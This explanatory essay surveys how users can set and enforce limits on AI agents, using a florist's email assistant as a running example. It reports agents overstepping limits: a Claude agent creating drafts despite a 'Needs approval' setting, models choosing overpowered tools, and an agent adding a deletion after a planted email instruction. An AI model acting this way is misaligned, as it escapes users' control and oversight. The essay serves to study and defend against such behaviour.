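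A product can have a built-in scope, or the model can negotiate one with the user. In OpenAI's example, a user asks for a business trip to London and tells the model to book everything. Before booking, the model lists what it plans to reserve, assumes that she prefers non-stop flights, proposes a $4,000 budget and a 24-hour deadline, neither of which she had mentioned, and asks for corrections. In another example, a user wants old promotional emails deleted, and the model offers to archive them and to show her a list before unsubscribing from any newsletters.

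A scope for the florist might be to answer questions about opening hours and existing orders, spend nothing, change no deliveries, hold complaints for her colleague, and stop on the day the shop reopens. She could read that in a few seconds. Unlike Yan's four categories, it allows and forbids actions based on the task, not on whether they involve sending or deleting.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* warns against setting a scope so narrow that users have to confirm trivial steps, because they might get used to confirming everything. The model may still ask for a wider scope, but only if it can't finish the task otherwise or if the results would be substantially better. That condition would have removed most of the overreach prompts in Yan's experiment. For example, an agent following the *Model Spec* shouldn't have offered a lounge pass, since the user didn't need one to get to the airport. Asking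 permission for things outside the task still causes trouble because people say yes.

These rules describe what models should do, and no experiment has tested whether users understand the scopes they agree to. In the London example, the model asks for a single yes to six items, and a hurried traveller might not notice the $4,000. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a new version of the document, organised around five values that include faithfulness to human intent and minimising harm. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the two versions "philosophically and practically similar", though the detailed rules on scope may have changed. According to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), the new version adds a section on human oversight, and OpenAI acknowledges that the models people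 use don't yet fully follow the document.

### Checks inside a longer task

Even a good plan can go wrong partway through. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, watched eight people use three existing agents for jobs such as planning a trip or turning scanned invoices into a spreadsheet. Seven disliked waiting until the end to find out whether the agent had got it right. But they didn't want to approve every step either. One said that if it came to that, "I'd rather do it myself".

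When the result was wrong, people usually went back through the agent's steps until they found the first mistake, explained how to correct it, and waited while the agent redid the rest. Zhou and colleagues turned this pattern into a method for choosing when to ask the user to check. Suppose she has confirmed everything up to step i, and the next check comes after step j. The expected time to finish the task is:

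T(i, j) = c + P(i, j) × T*(j) + Σₘ q(m) × [find(m) + fix(m) + redo(m, j) + T*(m − 1)]

Here c is the time she needs to check, and P(i, j) is the probability that the agent has made no mistake since step i. The sum covers each step m where the first mistake could be, and q(m) is the probability that the first mistake is at step m. The terms in brackets are the time she spends finding and correcting the mistake, the time the agent needs to redo the work, and the time to finish from there. T* is the lowest expected time to finish from a given step, so the method starts at the final check and works backwards.

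Frequent checks add more of c, while rare ones mean longer searches for errors and more work to redo. Even an agent that gets each step right 90% of the time completes only 35% of ten-step tasks without a mistake.

The researchers then had 48 people from a university community supervise a simulated agent that filled a shopping cart, edited images and played a cooking game. Everyone did each task once with checks placed by this method and once with a single check at the end. The extra checks reduced the average time from 265 to 229 seconds, and 39 of the 48 preferred them. Each check was also quicker, because people had fewer steps to remember.

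The benefit of the extra checks depended almost entirely on when the agent made its mistake. They shortened the task by about 29% when the mistake came early and by about 2% when it came in the middle, but lengthened it by 4.5% when the mistake came late. Every run in this comparison contained a mistake. In a run without one, extra checks would only add time, so a more reliable agent would need fewer of them than these results suggest.

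For the florist, this is a good way to supervise a repetitive job. If the agent is copying 60 orders into her delivery calendar and has confused the day with the month, checking the first five entries will save her from correcting the other 55. This method doesn't suit replies to customers, because the check comes after the step and the agent can't take back an email it has sent. Zhou and colleagues recognise this limit and suggest that future versions include compulsory checks for high-stakes actions, however reliable the agent seems.

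### Widening autonomy in stages

One participant compared the agent to a new employee, whose work he would check at intermediate stages until the employee had done the job correctly several times. People seem to check agents less as they use them more. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, this had risen to more than 40%.

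Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn is a stretch of work between the agent starting and stopping. Anthropic concludes that people still oversee the agent as they gain experience, but by watching and stepping in rather than approving each action. People most often interrupted to supply missing technical information or a correction (32% of cases).

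The data can't show that individual users became more trusting. People who reach 750 sessions may have been unusually confident from the beginning, and those who had a bad experience may have stopped using the product. Claude Code asked for approval by default at the time, so some users may have wanted to give it more autonomy from the start but only found the setting later. These users were also mostly writing software and could see the agent at work, while the florist on a beach can't interrupt an agent that writes and sends a reply in seconds.

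She could copy the gradual part, though, by starting the agent a few days before she leaves. It would write drafts while she is still in the shop, and she would correct and send them. Once its answers about opening hours needed no more corrections, she could let it send those and keep reviewing the rest. In the method by Zhou and colleagues, the estimate of the agent's reliability can rise in the same way. If the agent starts with the equivalent of a successes and b failures, then after s further successes and f failures the estimate is:

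(a + s) / (a + b + s + f)

An agent that starts at eight successes and two failures has an estimated reliability of 80%. After 40 good replies in a row, the estimate is 48/50, or 96%.

A run of correct replies is limited evidence that mistakes are rare. An agent with a 7% error rate would still have about a 5% chance of getting 40 replies right in a row. At 40 replies a day, it would then send nearly three wrong ones daily, with nobody checking them. Two quiet days in the shop might also not include a funeral or an angry customer. A trial should therefore include invented difficult messages, like the rehearsals that Long and colleagues built, and the florist should widen the agent's autonomy only for the kinds of message it has handled.

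Drafts that the user sends without reading shouldn't count as successes, so the assistant could ask her to read ten closely instead of glancing at all 80. She should also be the one to decide each time whether to give the assistant more autonomy.

### A moment for each group of choices

The agent should ask about access at setup, when the florist has time to think about which accounts to connect. If she doesn't let it delete mail, she won't have to watch for deletions later in the week. Yan's participants could have ruled out access to private data before the day began, but most waited to be asked and then usually said yes. Initial access should be narrow, because adding a folder later is easier than finding out what the agent has already read. If the agent needs more access, it should name the task and ask only for the access that task requires.

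The florist should make decisions about autonomy at more than one point. Before she leaves, she should set firm rules for the kinds of action she can already judge, such as allowing answers about opening hours and forbidding refunds. She will probably draw the line between a question and a complaint better after seeing some drafts, so that rule can wait for the trial. If the agent has a large job with foreseeable steps, it should show her the plan first and have her check an early part of the work. The agent can then keep permission prompts for actions that are rare, hard to undo and too dependent on the details for a rule, such as changing the address for a wedding delivery. She might read these prompts, since there would be only two or three a week.

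The florist has to decide how the agent should handle failures before it starts, because the failure may be that nobody can reach her. She can name a colleague at setup and use the trial to test whether messages reach him. But she can't foresee every problem. Anthropic found that when Claude Code stopped on its own, the most common reason, in 35% of cases, was to offer a choice between approaches. Such choices often appear only once the work is under way. The florist therefore needs a rule for problems that no other rule covers. The agent should hold the message, tell the customer that a person will reply, and pass the question to her colleague.

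## Turning answers into settings that hold

Before she leaves, the florist tells the agent, "Reply to orders, but never promise refunds." If the agent only keeps this sentence among its instructions, it may still promise a refund, just as Summer Yue's agent deleted mail after she had told it to wait. To enforce the florist's answer, software has to turn that answer into a rule it can check, show her the rule, block actions that break it, and let her change it later, though each step can lose part of what she meant.

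Michael and Roesner compared 21 proposed systems on how users state a rule, how the system derives an internal version of it, and how the system enforces that version. Twelve keep the user's effort low, mostly by accepting plain language or predicting what the user wants. Eleven use formally defined rules, which have one exact meaning. Twelve enforce rules with deterministic checks, which always give the same result for the same action. No system fully combines all three. The florist needs all three more than most people do, because she can't write a formal rule or tell when an inconsistent check has let something through.

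### What her sentence leaves open

Suppose a customer writes on Friday night that her roses arrived dead and she wants her money back. The agent should reply because the message concerns an order, but the florist hasn't said whether it should deal with the complaint or only acknowledge it, or whether a replacement bouquet counts as a refund. If the agent writes "I'm sure we can sort this out", the customer may well read that as a promise, though it isn't strictly one.

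The assistant can show her this message and ask what she would want. Suppose she wants to tell the customer that a person will reply, without offering money, credit or new flowers. That is clearer and stricter than the sentence she typed, so the assistant should store the clarified rule with the example. If it keeps only "never promise refunds", whatever software translates the rule later won't have enough information to determine whether the replacement bouquet is allowed.

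### From a sentence to a rule software can check

The surveyed systems accept rules in several forms, and the table shows how each form would apply to the florist. One system appears in two rows because it accepts both plain language and fixed options.

| How the user states the rule | Systems | The florist's version | What gets lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain language | 6 | Her own sentence | Nothing yet, but software still has to interpret it |
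| Fixed options | 5 | "Send email: always, once or never" | The difference between confirming an order and promising a refund |
| Security labels | 3 | "Customer addresses are private" | Anything other than where data may go |
| Structured rules | 2 | "Block messages containing 'refund'" | "We'll return your money" |
| Program code | 1 | Any test a programmer can write | Her ability to write or check it |
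| No statement by the user | 5 | The system predicts a rule from her request | Her say in what the rule is |

The system in two rows is the one that Sharma and Grossman (2026), in *AC4A*, built to accept plain language without leaving the final check to a language model. Each permission pairs an action, such as read, write or create, with a part of the user's data. An application arranges its data as a tree, so a calendar might branch into years, months and days. If the florist types "let the agent see my December deliveries", a language model translates this into permission to read December 2026, and she can correct the translation before it takes effect. After that, AC4A intercepts every request the agent makes to the calendar. The calendar's own code lists what the request needs, and AC4A subtracts what she has granted:

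remaining = needed − granted

AC4A allows a request only if the permissions already granted cover everything it needs. Here, it refuses a request to read from 20 November to 10 December because the permissions cover December but not November. It checks each action separately, so permission to read never counts as permission to write.

The weak point is that AC4A has to rely on the calendar's code. If that code rounds up to whole months, the florist must grant access to all of November to show the agent the last eleven days. If it wrongly reports that a request needs only December, the agent can read November deliveries and AC4A won't detect it.

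A rule can also end up broader than the task requires. Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *MiniScope*, address this by calculating the smallest set of permissions that covers the agent's plan. Their system reads a service's documentation to learn which commands each permission allows. It then solves this problem:

minimise Σᵥ cost(v) × xᵥ, where every planned command has at least one chosen permission that allows it

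Here xᵥ is 1 if the agent gets permission v and 0 if it doesn't, and cost(v) is the number of commands that v allows. Suppose, for illustration, that permission to read mail allows 15 commands, permission to manage drafts and send allows 10, and a broader permission covering both allows 40. An agent that needs to read and draft gets the two narrow permissions, which together allow 25 commands. If it later needs something else, the system keeps what the user has already granted and looks for the smallest addition.

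Language models were worse at this. Zhu and colleagues gave five models the same plans and permission lists for ten real services, including Gmail and Slack. Three commercial models found the smallest set of permissions for 70 to 83% of requests, and two open-weight models did so for 20 to 34%. These were 2025 models, and newer ones would probably do better, but the calculation is also faster and costs almost nothing to run.

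The smallest set isn't always the safest, though. Counting commands treats permanent deletion the same as listing a folder's name, unless somebody gives them different weights. There may also be more than one smallest set. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) says that MiniScope's developers don't discuss this possibility.

Both systems work with commands and data, while the florist thinks about consequences such as spending money. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* tests a way to connect the two. Ting Yan had a language model read each tool's name, description and input format and label what the tool can do. A rule such as "never spend money" then covers every tool labeled as able to spend money. Yan compared the model's labels with those of three people, using tools chosen partly because they were ambiguous. On 100 tools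 not used to refine its instructions, the model exactly matched the people's action labels for 69% and got the main action right for 90%.

When Yan simulated a "never" rule for each kind of action, the classifier failed to stop 14% of the tools that the rule should have covered and wrongly stopped 4% of the others. Sending low-confidence cases to the user reduced the misses to 11% but raised the needless interruptions to 7%. It helped so little because only 3 of 120 tools fell below the classifier's confidence threshold. Yan also ran the classifier ten times on each of ten difficult tools, and five of them received different action labels from one run to another. The software saves the first label it gets, which keeps a rule consistent but also preserves any mistake. Yan concludes that the classifier isn't reliable enough to be a security boundary by itself. The test didn't include tools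 with deliberately misleading descriptions.

None of this settles the florist's rule about promises. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* lists several levels at which software can limit an agent: the tools it can see, whether the current step needs a tool, the details of a particular call, the data that comes back, and what a sub-agent inherits. Leaving her payment account unconnected is a limit on tools, and it reliably prevents the agent from issuing refunds, but a promise is only text in an email. The same command sends "Your roses will arrive on Friday" and "We'll refund your $80", so software has to check the message itself to tell them apart. A search for the word "refund" would miss many promises and would block "I'm afraid I can't discuss refunds". A language model would judge the meaning better but would sometimes be wrong.

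She could instead let the agent send only texts that she has approved, with blanks for the customer's name, the delivery date and the opening hours, and have it leave everything else as a draft. Ordinary code can check that a message matches an approved text, and none of those texts would offer a refund. Customers would get stiffer replies, and the agent could still enter the wrong date, but the most important part of her rule would no longer depend on a model's judgement.

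### Reading the rule back

The florist can catch a bad translation only if she sees it. AC4A can display its permissions as ordinary sentences. *Hedwig* (Shukla, Feng and Wang, 2026) describes a coding agent that also tells the user how firmly it will apply a rule. When a programmer tells Hedwig never to change files in a certain folder, it proposes a hard constraint, which its software enforces whatever the model decides. When he asks it to avoid creating new files "unless clearly necessary", it proposes guidance, which only influences the model. He confirms Hedwig's interpretation before it saves the rule.

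The florist's sentence needs both treatments, and an honest summary would keep them apart:

- The agent can't issue refunds, because it has no access to your payment account.
- It can send only the four replies you approved.
- In drafts, it has instructions not to offer refunds, but it may sometimes get this wrong, so check before you send.

Software should build this summary from the stored rule. A language model working from her original sentence will probably write "The agent will never promise refunds" even when the stored rule only blocks one word. MiniScope avoids that problem by showing the service's own description of each permission, but Android users misread descriptions of this kind in the interviews by Felt and colleagues. It would help to run the message about the dead roses through the stored rule and show her the result.

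It is unclear how often nonexperts would spot a wrong translation, because Sharma and Grossman demonstrated AC4A with worked cases and Shukla and colleagues tested Hedwig with simulated decisions.

### Enforcing the rule outside the model

Models often choose more powerful tools than they need. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a test with 544 scenarios in which 6 of 11 agents chose an unnecessarily powerful tool more than 30% of the time. The check on what an agent may do therefore belongs in the harness, the software and configuration through which a model uses tools and affects anything outside itself (United Nations University, *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness*, 2026). However, an audit of common agent frameworks in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) found that they limit which tools an agent has but don't, by default, check whether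 it may make each call. Unless the developer adds that check, an agent allowed to send email can send any email.

MiniScope closes part of the gap by keeping the user's real login details away from the agent. The agent attaches a temporary token to each request, and MiniScope checks the request against the token's permissions before adding the login details and forwarding it. In one of the paper's examples, an incoming email contains an instruction to delete it after replying, and the agent adds the deletion to its plan. The agent only has permission to read mail at that point, so MiniScope asks the user for permission to send and delete, and she can refuse. But once a user has allowed sending, MiniScope won't stop the agent from following an emailed instruction to send its reply to a different address, because it doesn't check the details of a request that falls within a permission.

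Users could still face many of these prompts. When Zhu and colleagues simulated three months of Gmail requests, the simulated users had to confirm 18 to 60% of them, depending on how cautious they were. For a user who was moderately careful about security, approving each command separately would have taken about four times as many confirmations.

When an agent uses a web browser, AC4A hides the parts of a page that the agent has no permission to see, but leaves visible anything that its configuration file doesn't mention. So if a supplier redesigns its website, prices that AC4A used to hide could reappear. Enforcement code can also contain ordinary bugs, and Michael and Roesner found no system whose developers had formally proved that their checks work as intended.

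### When the settings screen is wrong

A florist who has chosen "Needs approval" has no reason to doubt the setting and wouldn't think to test it. Michael and Roesner tested five commercial agents by repeating the same tasks under each available setting, then withdrawing the permission and trying again.

As the first section described, Claude sometimes created an email draft without asking, even when the setting on the screen was "Needs approval". The browser's log recorded that the request required no approval. The researchers reproduced this in fresh sessions at least three times in June and July 2026 and reported it to Anthropic on 2 July. Users could stop it only by removing Claude's access to the tool. An unwanted draft does no harm by itself, and the researchers don't report an unapproved email being sent, but the florist would have relied on an approval prompt that didn't always appear.

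Once a user had let Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for desktop computers, read or delete files in a folder, she couldn't withdraw that permission within the app. New sessions started without the permission, but old ones stayed in the history and regained it when she reopened them. As far as the researchers could tell, she could end the access for good only through the operating system, where that was possible, or by uninstalling the app.

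Both findings describe the products as they were in mid-2026. The paper reports no fix, though Anthropic may have made one. The UW Security and Privacy Research Lab's *Security, Privacy, and Safety for Agentic AI Systems* lists the paper for a workshop in December 2026. Auto mode is now the default, so whether an action needs approval depends on the mode as well as the tool's setting.

Other products did better on this point. OpenAI's coding agent Codex showed automatic review as a separate setting that was off by default. In its chat mode, ChatGPT asked the user to approve every action covered by a permission. But Zhu and colleagues had found in 2025 that ChatGPT's Gmail connection, which the interface presented as read-only, requested permission to change and delete mail. It could use 50 commands, although its advertised functions needed only 32. Its Google Calendar connection had the same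 problem. Claude's connections for both services requested only the permissions they needed.

All of this can happen without the agent lying. A label can describe stricter limits than the software enforces, a permission can remain after the task it was for is finished, and a connection can allow more than its description mentions. Asking the agent won't reliably uncover these problems. Claude explained the unapproved draft only after creating it, and the browser's log was better evidence than that explanation. AC4A also logs when a user added or removed each permission and which requests it allowed or blocked. A settings page could use that log to show the florist what the agent can currently do.

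The assistant can also test important settings before she leaves. It could have the agent try to send her a message that matches none of the approved texts. If the message arrives, the limit isn't working.

### Caps, stopping, undo and notification

Blocking an action leaves the agent's task unfinished, so someone has to decide what the agent does next. AC4A offers four modes for this. In "Ask", the agent requests the missing permission. In "Skip", it suggests a workaround or asks how to proceed. In "Infer", a language model works out which permission is missing and waits for the user to approve it. In "YOLO", the permission is granted automatically and the agent tries again.

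If an agent may not offer refunds, "Skip" might lead it to offer a credit note instead, and "YOLO" removes the limit altogether, as Sharma and Grossman acknowledge. The mode is also only an instruction in the agent's prompt, so AC4A reliably blocks the action, but the model may not then do what the florist chose. Her fallback is to tell the customer that a person will reply and to pass the message to her colleague. It would be safer as a fixed routine that starts whenever the software blocks a reply.

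Similar reasoning applies to her other failure settings. The table gives one possible version of each, assuming she lets the agent pay couriers from a separate account.

| Setting | Her choice | What can enforce it | What it doesn't prevent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending cap | $60 a week for couriers | The payment provider declines anything above it | Several needless deliveries within the cap |
| Stop condition | Pause after 60 replies in a day | Software between the agent and Gmail counts them | A mistake repeated 59 times |
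| Undo | Replies wait ten minutes before they go out | A queue for outgoing mail | Mistakes that nobody notices in ten minutes |
| Notification | Her colleague gets a text if the agent stops | A separate program that expects an hourly signal | A colleague with his phone off |

The source of a check's figures matters as much as the limit. *Janus* (2026) describes a system that records evidence and checks each action with real effects against set limits before the agent takes it. In a small test with one model and fifty applications, the limits held when the model would have exceeded them. However, the checks rely on facts the agent declares. If the florist's agent misreads a $120 courier bill as $12, a check on the declared amount will pass it. A cap at the payment provider applies to the actual charge.

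The notification should also come from a separate program, since an agent that has crashed or used up its allowance can't report it. For everything less urgent, Hedwig's approach would suit the florist. Hedwig handles safe actions silently and lists them in a summary at the end, marks borderline ones with a one-line note, and stops to ask only about the riskiest. An evening message could tell her how many replies went out, which ones the agent held, and what the software blocked.

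### When a few answers stand in for many

She can't write a rule for every situation, so several research groups have tried to predict a user's decisions from the ones she has already made. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked 205 people to train an imaginary assistant by deciding whether it could share particular data with particular tools, such as passport details with a travel service. For each item, they chose "always", "never", or a yes or no for that occasion only.

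The researchers then combined two ways of predicting an answer. A language model read the person's earlier decisions, along with details such as age group and attitude to privacy. A second model used collaborative filtering, the technique behind many product recommendations, to find people who had made similar decisions. It passed its most confident predictions to the language model, which made the final choice.

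The combination was right 85.1% of the time, and 94.4% of the time on the quarter of cases where it was most confident. When it had none of a person's earlier decisions, its accuracy was 66.9%. A system that always shared would have done better, because about 69% of the decisions in the data were to share. Answers to just one to four requests raised the predictor's accuracy by 10.8 percentage points.

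Mistakes also have different consequences. The predictor would have shared 15.2% of the items that people had refused to share. It did worst with people whose choices varied. It was right only 49% of the time about one person, who shared freely in some areas, such as travel, but usually refused in others, such as finance.

The test also left out the hardest answers. Wu and colleagues kept only "always" and "never", which made up fewer than half of answers on average, and dropped decisions for one occasion, where people had declined to make a rule. The predictor can also learn people's mistakes. When participants wrongly believed that a tool needed some data, they shared it 78.2% of the time. Finally, the participants were deciding about their own information, whereas the florist would be deciding about her customers' addresses.

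Hedwig learns from which actions the user approves or refuses. A simple statistical model scores each proposed change to a program on 13 features, including its size, how much it could affect, and how often the user has approved or refused similar changes. The model updates after every decision. After several refusals for one file, Hedwig asks more often about similar changes there, and after several approvals it asks less often. Hedwig applies hard constraints first, so no number of approvals can override them.

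Shukla and colleagues compared Hedwig with Claude Code on 11 changes to a small program, using invented histories for a cautious and a permissive programmer. A language model judged that the cautious programmer should see four of the changes. Hedwig asked about all four and two others. Claude Code, which had the programmer's preferences as written instructions, asked about only two and let through two changes that the instructions required it to show him. For the permissive programmer, who needed no questions, Hedwig asked four questions and Claude Code asked none. The test was very small and involved no real programmers, but the missed changes are another example of written instructions failing without enforcement.

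However, an approval in one case isn't a rule. The florist's answer about the midnight refund demand left open which other messages to hold, and she might approve a $15 refund for wilted lilies only because she was feeling generous. In *Janus* (a different system from the one with the same name above), Brigham, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) built six permission assistants and tested them in three scenarios with three kinds of simulated user. None of the six worked best everywhere. One of them turns a single decision into a broader rule, and according to Yan's summary, a rule that suited one case sometimes didn't fit a later one.

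The user may be the only one who knows some of the relevant facts. In an example from Brigham and colleagues, somebody emails to ask for the details of a family reunion. The agent may have no way to tell whether the sender is a relative or a stranger. Earlier approvals for other relatives wouldn't settle that question.

An agent can avoid overgeneralising from an approval by reusing it only for the same action. In AgentScope's *permission system*, once the user accepts a suggested rule, identical later calls go through without a prompt. This is safe but would rarely help with email, because few messages are identical. The agent would be more useful if it proposed a narrow rule and let the florist confirm it. Predictions could help the agent choose which rule to propose, or make it more careful, but they shouldn't loosen "never promise refunds", which she stated herself.

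### Changing and ending permission

By Wednesday, the florist may change her mind and want to let her agent offer replacement bouquets. Only six of the 21 systems in the survey clearly let users change or withdraw a permission later, and two of those six allow it only between sessions. Two other systems adjust their rules whenever the user allows or refuses an action, but the user can't prevent or reverse the adjustment. Commercial agents generally handled later changes better, despite the trouble with Cowork's folders.

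Removing a permission may not remove the access it gave. If the florist first lets the agent read her calendar for December 2026 and later for the whole year, AC4A keeps both permissions. Deleting the one for the year still leaves the agent access to December, and deleting only the one for December changes nothing because the other covers it. AC4A warns about the overlap only if she adds the larger permission first. The software could instead show her what the agent can still access when she removes a permission.

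Learned permissions need the same attention. Hedwig lets users withdraw one learned preference, for a particular file or kind of change, and keep the rest. Without that option, the florist might have to either keep a bad generalisation or start again from nothing.

A permission can also be right for every action during the week but no longer needed the day after. *CreepScope* (2026) distinguishes authorising each call correctly from ensuring that the agent loses access it no longer needs, and the first doesn't guarantee the second. MiniScope discards permissions given for one session when the session ends, but keeps those marked "Always allow". For the florist, it's better to give every permission an end date, when the software cancels it unless she renews it.

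Ending access won't remove what the agent has already copied into its memory, its drafts or a summary for her colleague, so the assistant should list those copies and offer to delete them. It should then repeat Michael and Roesner's test by asking the agent to open her newest email, once in a new session and once in the old one.

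## Training and testing agents to ask well

The florist gets these settings only if the assistant asks about them, and telling a model to ask questions works better for some models than others. In *Ambig-SWE*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) gave coding agents reports of software faults, some complete and some with important details removed, and encouraged questions mildly, moderately or strongly. Qwen 3 Coder asked nothing under any of the three prompts. With moderate encouragement, Llama 3.1 70B asked questions on 91% of the incomplete reports but also on 95% of the complete ones. DeepSeek-v2 asked less as the encouragement grew stronger. Claude Sonnet 4 did best, asking questions on 82% of the incomplete reports and 3% of the complete ones with strong encouragement.

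These models are now old, but they clearly benefited from asking questions. When the researchers required every agent to ask something, Claude Sonnet 4 fixed 89% as many faults as it did with the full reports. It usually searched the code first and asked only about what it couldn't find there. It learned roughly as much from about four questions per report as Qwen 3 Coder did from six. An assistant could similarly read the florist's calendar before asking her when the shop reopens.

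### Rewarding useful questions

Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, used reinforcement learning to train models to ask clarifying questions. In this method, a model tries many responses and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. In one of their examples, a user looking at a financial table for 2018 and 2019 asks for a figure without saying which year. The user only repeated the request when asked "Could you provide more context?", but gave the date when asked "Which period are you asking about?"

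Their method, CIGAsk, scores a question by how much the user's reply helps:

gain = log P(correct answer | conversation with the reply) − log P(correct answer | conversation without it)

The probabilities come from a frozen copy of the model, which doesn't change during training. If the reply raises the probability of the correct answer from 10% to 40%, the gain is log 4, or about 1.39. CIGAsk adds 0.3 times this gain to the model's score. If the model graded its own questions, the standard would keep changing as it trained. In a test of that setup, the model asked about only 23% of ambiguous requests, compared with 87% when the frozen copy did the grading.

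The gain can't teach a model to start asking, because a model that never asks never receives it. CIGAsk therefore adds 0.3 to the score if the model asks about an ambiguous request. It subtracts 0.3 if the model fails to ask about an ambiguous request or asks about a clear one. Answering a clear request directly adds nothing. If a request is ambiguous with probability p, this part of the score averages 0.6p − 0.3 when the model asks and −0.3p when it doesn't, so asking is better whenever p is above one third. The threshold would be one half if answering a clear request directly also added 0.3, so leaving out that bonus encourages the model to ask more often.

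The table shows how a model with 7 billion parameters did on 1,952 questions about financial tables. Answer quality, scored from 0 to 1, measures how closely the words of the final answer match the correct one.

| Rewards during training | Asked when ambiguous | Asked when clear | Answer quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 87.3% | 26.0% | 0.795 |
| Only the bonus for asking at the right time | 76.3% | 16.7% | 0.744 |
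| Only the gain from the reply | 17.1% | 3.6% | 0.736 |
| Neither | 8.7% | 3.5% | 0.683 |

The model asked for clarification on 26% of clear requests. Only about 16% of the requests in this collection are ambiguous, so around three in five of its questions would be needless. With the same training, a different model, Gemma-2-9B, asked for clarification on 81.3% of ambiguous requests and only 3.1% of clear ones.

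The fixed threshold is a bigger problem for the florist's assistant. CIGAsk penalises a missed question equally whether the agent risks misfiling a message or wrongly refunding a wedding order. It also needs a correct answer for each request and a label saying whether the request is ambiguous. Someone can look up the answer when it is a figure in a table, but not when it depends on whether this florist wants to read every reply.

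### Rewarding questions the user can answer

A relevant question is useless if the user doesn't know the answer. Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) trained a small model, CLARITI, to take this into account when asking about software faults. They first had GPT-5 rewrite fault reports to leave out certain kinds of information, which cut a coding agent's success rate from 43.8% to 23.7%. They then estimated how much each kind mattered. Details of the error, such as the message a program shows when it crashes, had the highest estimate, but the estimates were too uncertain to rank the kinds firmly.

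CLARITI's reward for a set of questions has four equal parts:

reward = ¼ × (share not already answered + share specific to this report + share the user can answer + average importance)

If too many questions ask for information already in the report, or could be asked about almost any report, the whole set scores zero. Without these two checks, a model could score well on answerability by asking for things the user has already told it.

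Given 250 incomplete reports, the coding agent fixed 22.4% of the faults without asking questions, compared with 41.6% when given the full reports. CLARITI's questions raised the rate to 36.8% and GPT-5's to 35.6%. The two did about equally well, since the difference is three reports, but CLARITI asked an average of 3.0 questions to GPT-5's 5.1. In one case where all of GPT-5's questions were unanswerable, CLARITI asked none.

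The reward for answerable questions seems to matter a lot, because success fell to 24.4% when the researchers removed it. They think unanswerable questions confuse the agent. However, the share of answerable questions fell only from 37.3% to 34.1%, which hardly seems enough to explain such a large drop in success. Before reinforcement learning, CLARITI had a slightly higher share (38.2%) but fixed only 24.2% of the faults, so something else about the questions must have changed too.

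Even the finished model asked mostly questions that the researchers counted as unanswerable, meaning that the full report didn't contain the answer, though a real user might know more than she wrote down. The answerable questions tended to ask for something the user could see or do, such as sharing a screenshot or reading out a version number, while the unanswerable ones often concerned the inner workings of a program. For the florist, "Which of these two price lists did you last send to a customer?" is likely to work better than "Which file should the agent treat as authoritative?"

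Developers of an assistant for agent setup could repeat CLARITI's method by leaving out one setup choice at a time and measuring how much harm each omission causes. They couldn't reuse CLARITI's weights, because those reflect what helps to fix software.

### Giving the agent a way to ask

The software around a model, called a harness, also affects how often the model asks questions. UnderSpecBench, by Ji and colleagues, is a set of deliberately vague maintenance tasks. On these tasks, Codex-5.1-mini asked a question in 31.8% of runs in OpenAI's Codex harness and 10.5% in another harness, OpenCode. The researchers suspect that Codex made asking easier by giving the model a dedicated tool for it. They didn't test this by adding or removing the tool, and the harnesses differ in other ways.

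The model asked more questions in Codex than in OpenCode, but it touched the wrong object or did too much about as often, in 32.6% of runs against 32.2%. It also completed the task safely less often in Codex, in 15.5% of runs against 25.3%. That comparison puts asking at a slight disadvantage, because the test treated a question as the agent's final response and nobody answered it.

The agents mostly asked about missing facts. They asked more often as the target of an instruction became less clear, but not reliably more often when the action itself was vague. The damage a mistake could do made little difference. Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, asked in 42.0% of runs when a mistake would stay contained and 47.1% when it could spread. An agent like this would probably ask the florist which Henderson order she means, but might not ask whether it may refund the order.

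Giving a model a tool for asking questions also doesn't guarantee that the model will use it. In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave every agent such a tool and removed details from office, coding and other tasks to create 285 incomplete versions. GPT-5.2 asked in 97% of runs on one set of tasks, while Gemini 3 Flash never asked on the coding tasks. Vague wording could be worse than a missing detail, because agents often guessed confidently at the meaning of a phrase like "the file" but noticed when no file was mentioned.

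Pu and colleagues also varied what the agent believed about the user's time. The table shows results from 300 runs with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Without asking questions, the agent completed 39.3% of the checked steps. The last column shows how much asking added to that percentage.

| What the agent learned about the user | Questions | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 186 | 23.3 |
| She is waiting beside the agent to answer | 266 | 25.6 |
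| She is working but available | 241 | 23.8 |
| She is very busy; interrupt only to prevent a factual failure | 124 | 16.7 |

When told that the user was waiting, the agent asked 80 more questions but gained only 2.3 points. When told that she was very busy, it asked 62 fewer and lost 6.6 points, so the questions it dropped were more valuable than the ones it had added. If the florist mentions that she is going on holiday and doesn't want to be disturbed, the agent may stop asking things she would have wanted to answer. It should instead ask before she leaves, or ask her colleague. The instruction about the busy user also made an exception only for factual failures, which might not cover an unwanted refund whose details were all correct.

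### Judging an action and taking it

Vendors usually test whether an agent asks enough by showing the model a proposed action and asking what it would do. *DelegationBench* suggests that the answers are a poor guide to how the agent behaves. Pochampally compared ten models with three students, and also arranged 96 of the 156 scenarios in 48 matched pairs. The scenarios in each pair differ in one feature: whether the user requested the action, what is at stake, whether the action is reversible, or whether other people will see it.

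Whether the user had requested the action affected the models' behavior most. In one pair of cases, the user asks the agent either to move a meeting or only to list conflicts, and the agent proposes moving the meeting both times. The models were 78 to 100 percentage points less likely to act when nobody had requested the action. The students were more willing to act without a request, and a majority would have done so in eight of the 12 unrequested cases. Making an action irreversible reduced the models' rate of acting by 17 to 63 percentage points.

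In DelegationBench, the models behaved almost the same whether or not other people would see the result. That could be a serious gap, because the students who used OpenClaw objected most to an email sent to a professor without a preview. But the benchmark tests each feature in only three kinds of situation, so this finding may not hold in others.

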